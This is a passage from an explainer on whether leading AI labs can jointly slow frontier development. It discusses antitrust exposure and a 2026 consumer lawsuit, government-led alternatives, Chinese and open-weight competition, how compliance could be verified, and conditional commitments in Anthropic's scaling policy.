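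The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree on. Sharing information about a security flaw is fairly safe, since federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of this kind were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Common tests are less clearly safe, because a lab that helps write a test may be able to use it to hold back a competitor's model. A joint cap on computing power or an agreed release date carries the most risk.

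On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's public reply as an acceptance, and they don't claim that the safety worries are fake. They are seeking triple damages and a court order.

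AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the large labs from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition.

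Many of the same experts would welcome official guidance. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the agreement. But the letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

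The government could protect the labs more fully by taking charge of the slowdown. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, the labs would not need an agreement with one another. A section of the Defense Production Act also lets competitors cooperate under federal supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. President Trump is unlikely to use it to slow AI, since he has dismissed the labs' safety concerns as a "hoax", according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

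Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for doing nothing, because it does not stop a lab from delaying its own model, admitting evaluators or lobbying for a law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three largest labs did not need a waiver to work together on safety and had been talking for weeks.

### China, open models and the problem of checking

An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models are, in most cases, no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a joint three-month American pause would delay the frontier by three months, but a two-year pause would delay it by a year at most. He therefore wants to combine an American slowdown with tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety work.

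Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to slow. Once a developer has released one, no later agreement can recall it. Many are also small and cheap to adapt, so rules written for a few large labs would not cover most of the people using them. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with American ones. A pause would still delay the dangers that appear first in the largest models, but by less than if competitors were further behind.

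Each lab would also need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. Inspectors could estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the electricity it uses. They would find it harder to tell whether a lab is using AI to design better training methods, because that work can run on fewer chips and looks like ordinary research. During its own delay, for example, Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. An evaluator with access to internal records could check such work inside one lab, but no evaluator is known to have that access at every leading American lab, let alone the Chinese ones.

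### "We will if they will"

These obstacles matter much more for some demands than for others:

| Demand | Can one lab meet it alone? | What could rivals take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators, publish risk reports | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Refuse a military contract | Yes | Most of the contract |
| Delay a model by a few weeks | Yes | Some customers, and the lead if it is short |
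| Stop training more capable models | Only at great cost | The lead, and in time many customers and researchers |

For the last demand, a lab can make its promise conditional on what others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments of this kind:

- If Anthropic has a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it takes to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
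- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their level of safety, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds, and the policy leaves that judgment to the company. Since April 2026 the policy has also explicitly allowed, but not required, Anthropic to pause in other circumstances.

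A lab can easily escape a promise that takes effect only once every competitor has met a condition. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 80 percent chance of meeting it. The chance that all four do is 41 percent. If the promise took effect once any three had met it, the chance would be 82 percent, but the lab would have to accept the risk from the fourth.

Whether such promises can work depends on what executives want. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing even if the others slow down. In that case, a lab that promises to slow down will be tempted to break its promise, so there needs to be a penalty for breaking it. If executives would rather slow down whenever their rivals do, as Altman told his staff, they mainly need proof that the others have slowed. A campaign could test whether executives are sincere by asking each lab what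 would trigger a slowdown, what evidence it would accept and how long the delay would last.

Public conditional promises carry a legal risk, because the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit built their case on an exchange of such promises. A company may generally watch its competitors and respond on its own, as Anthropic's policy provides, but it may not agree with them to hold back. Labs would face less legal risk if each gave its conditions to a government agency that could impose the delay on all of them.
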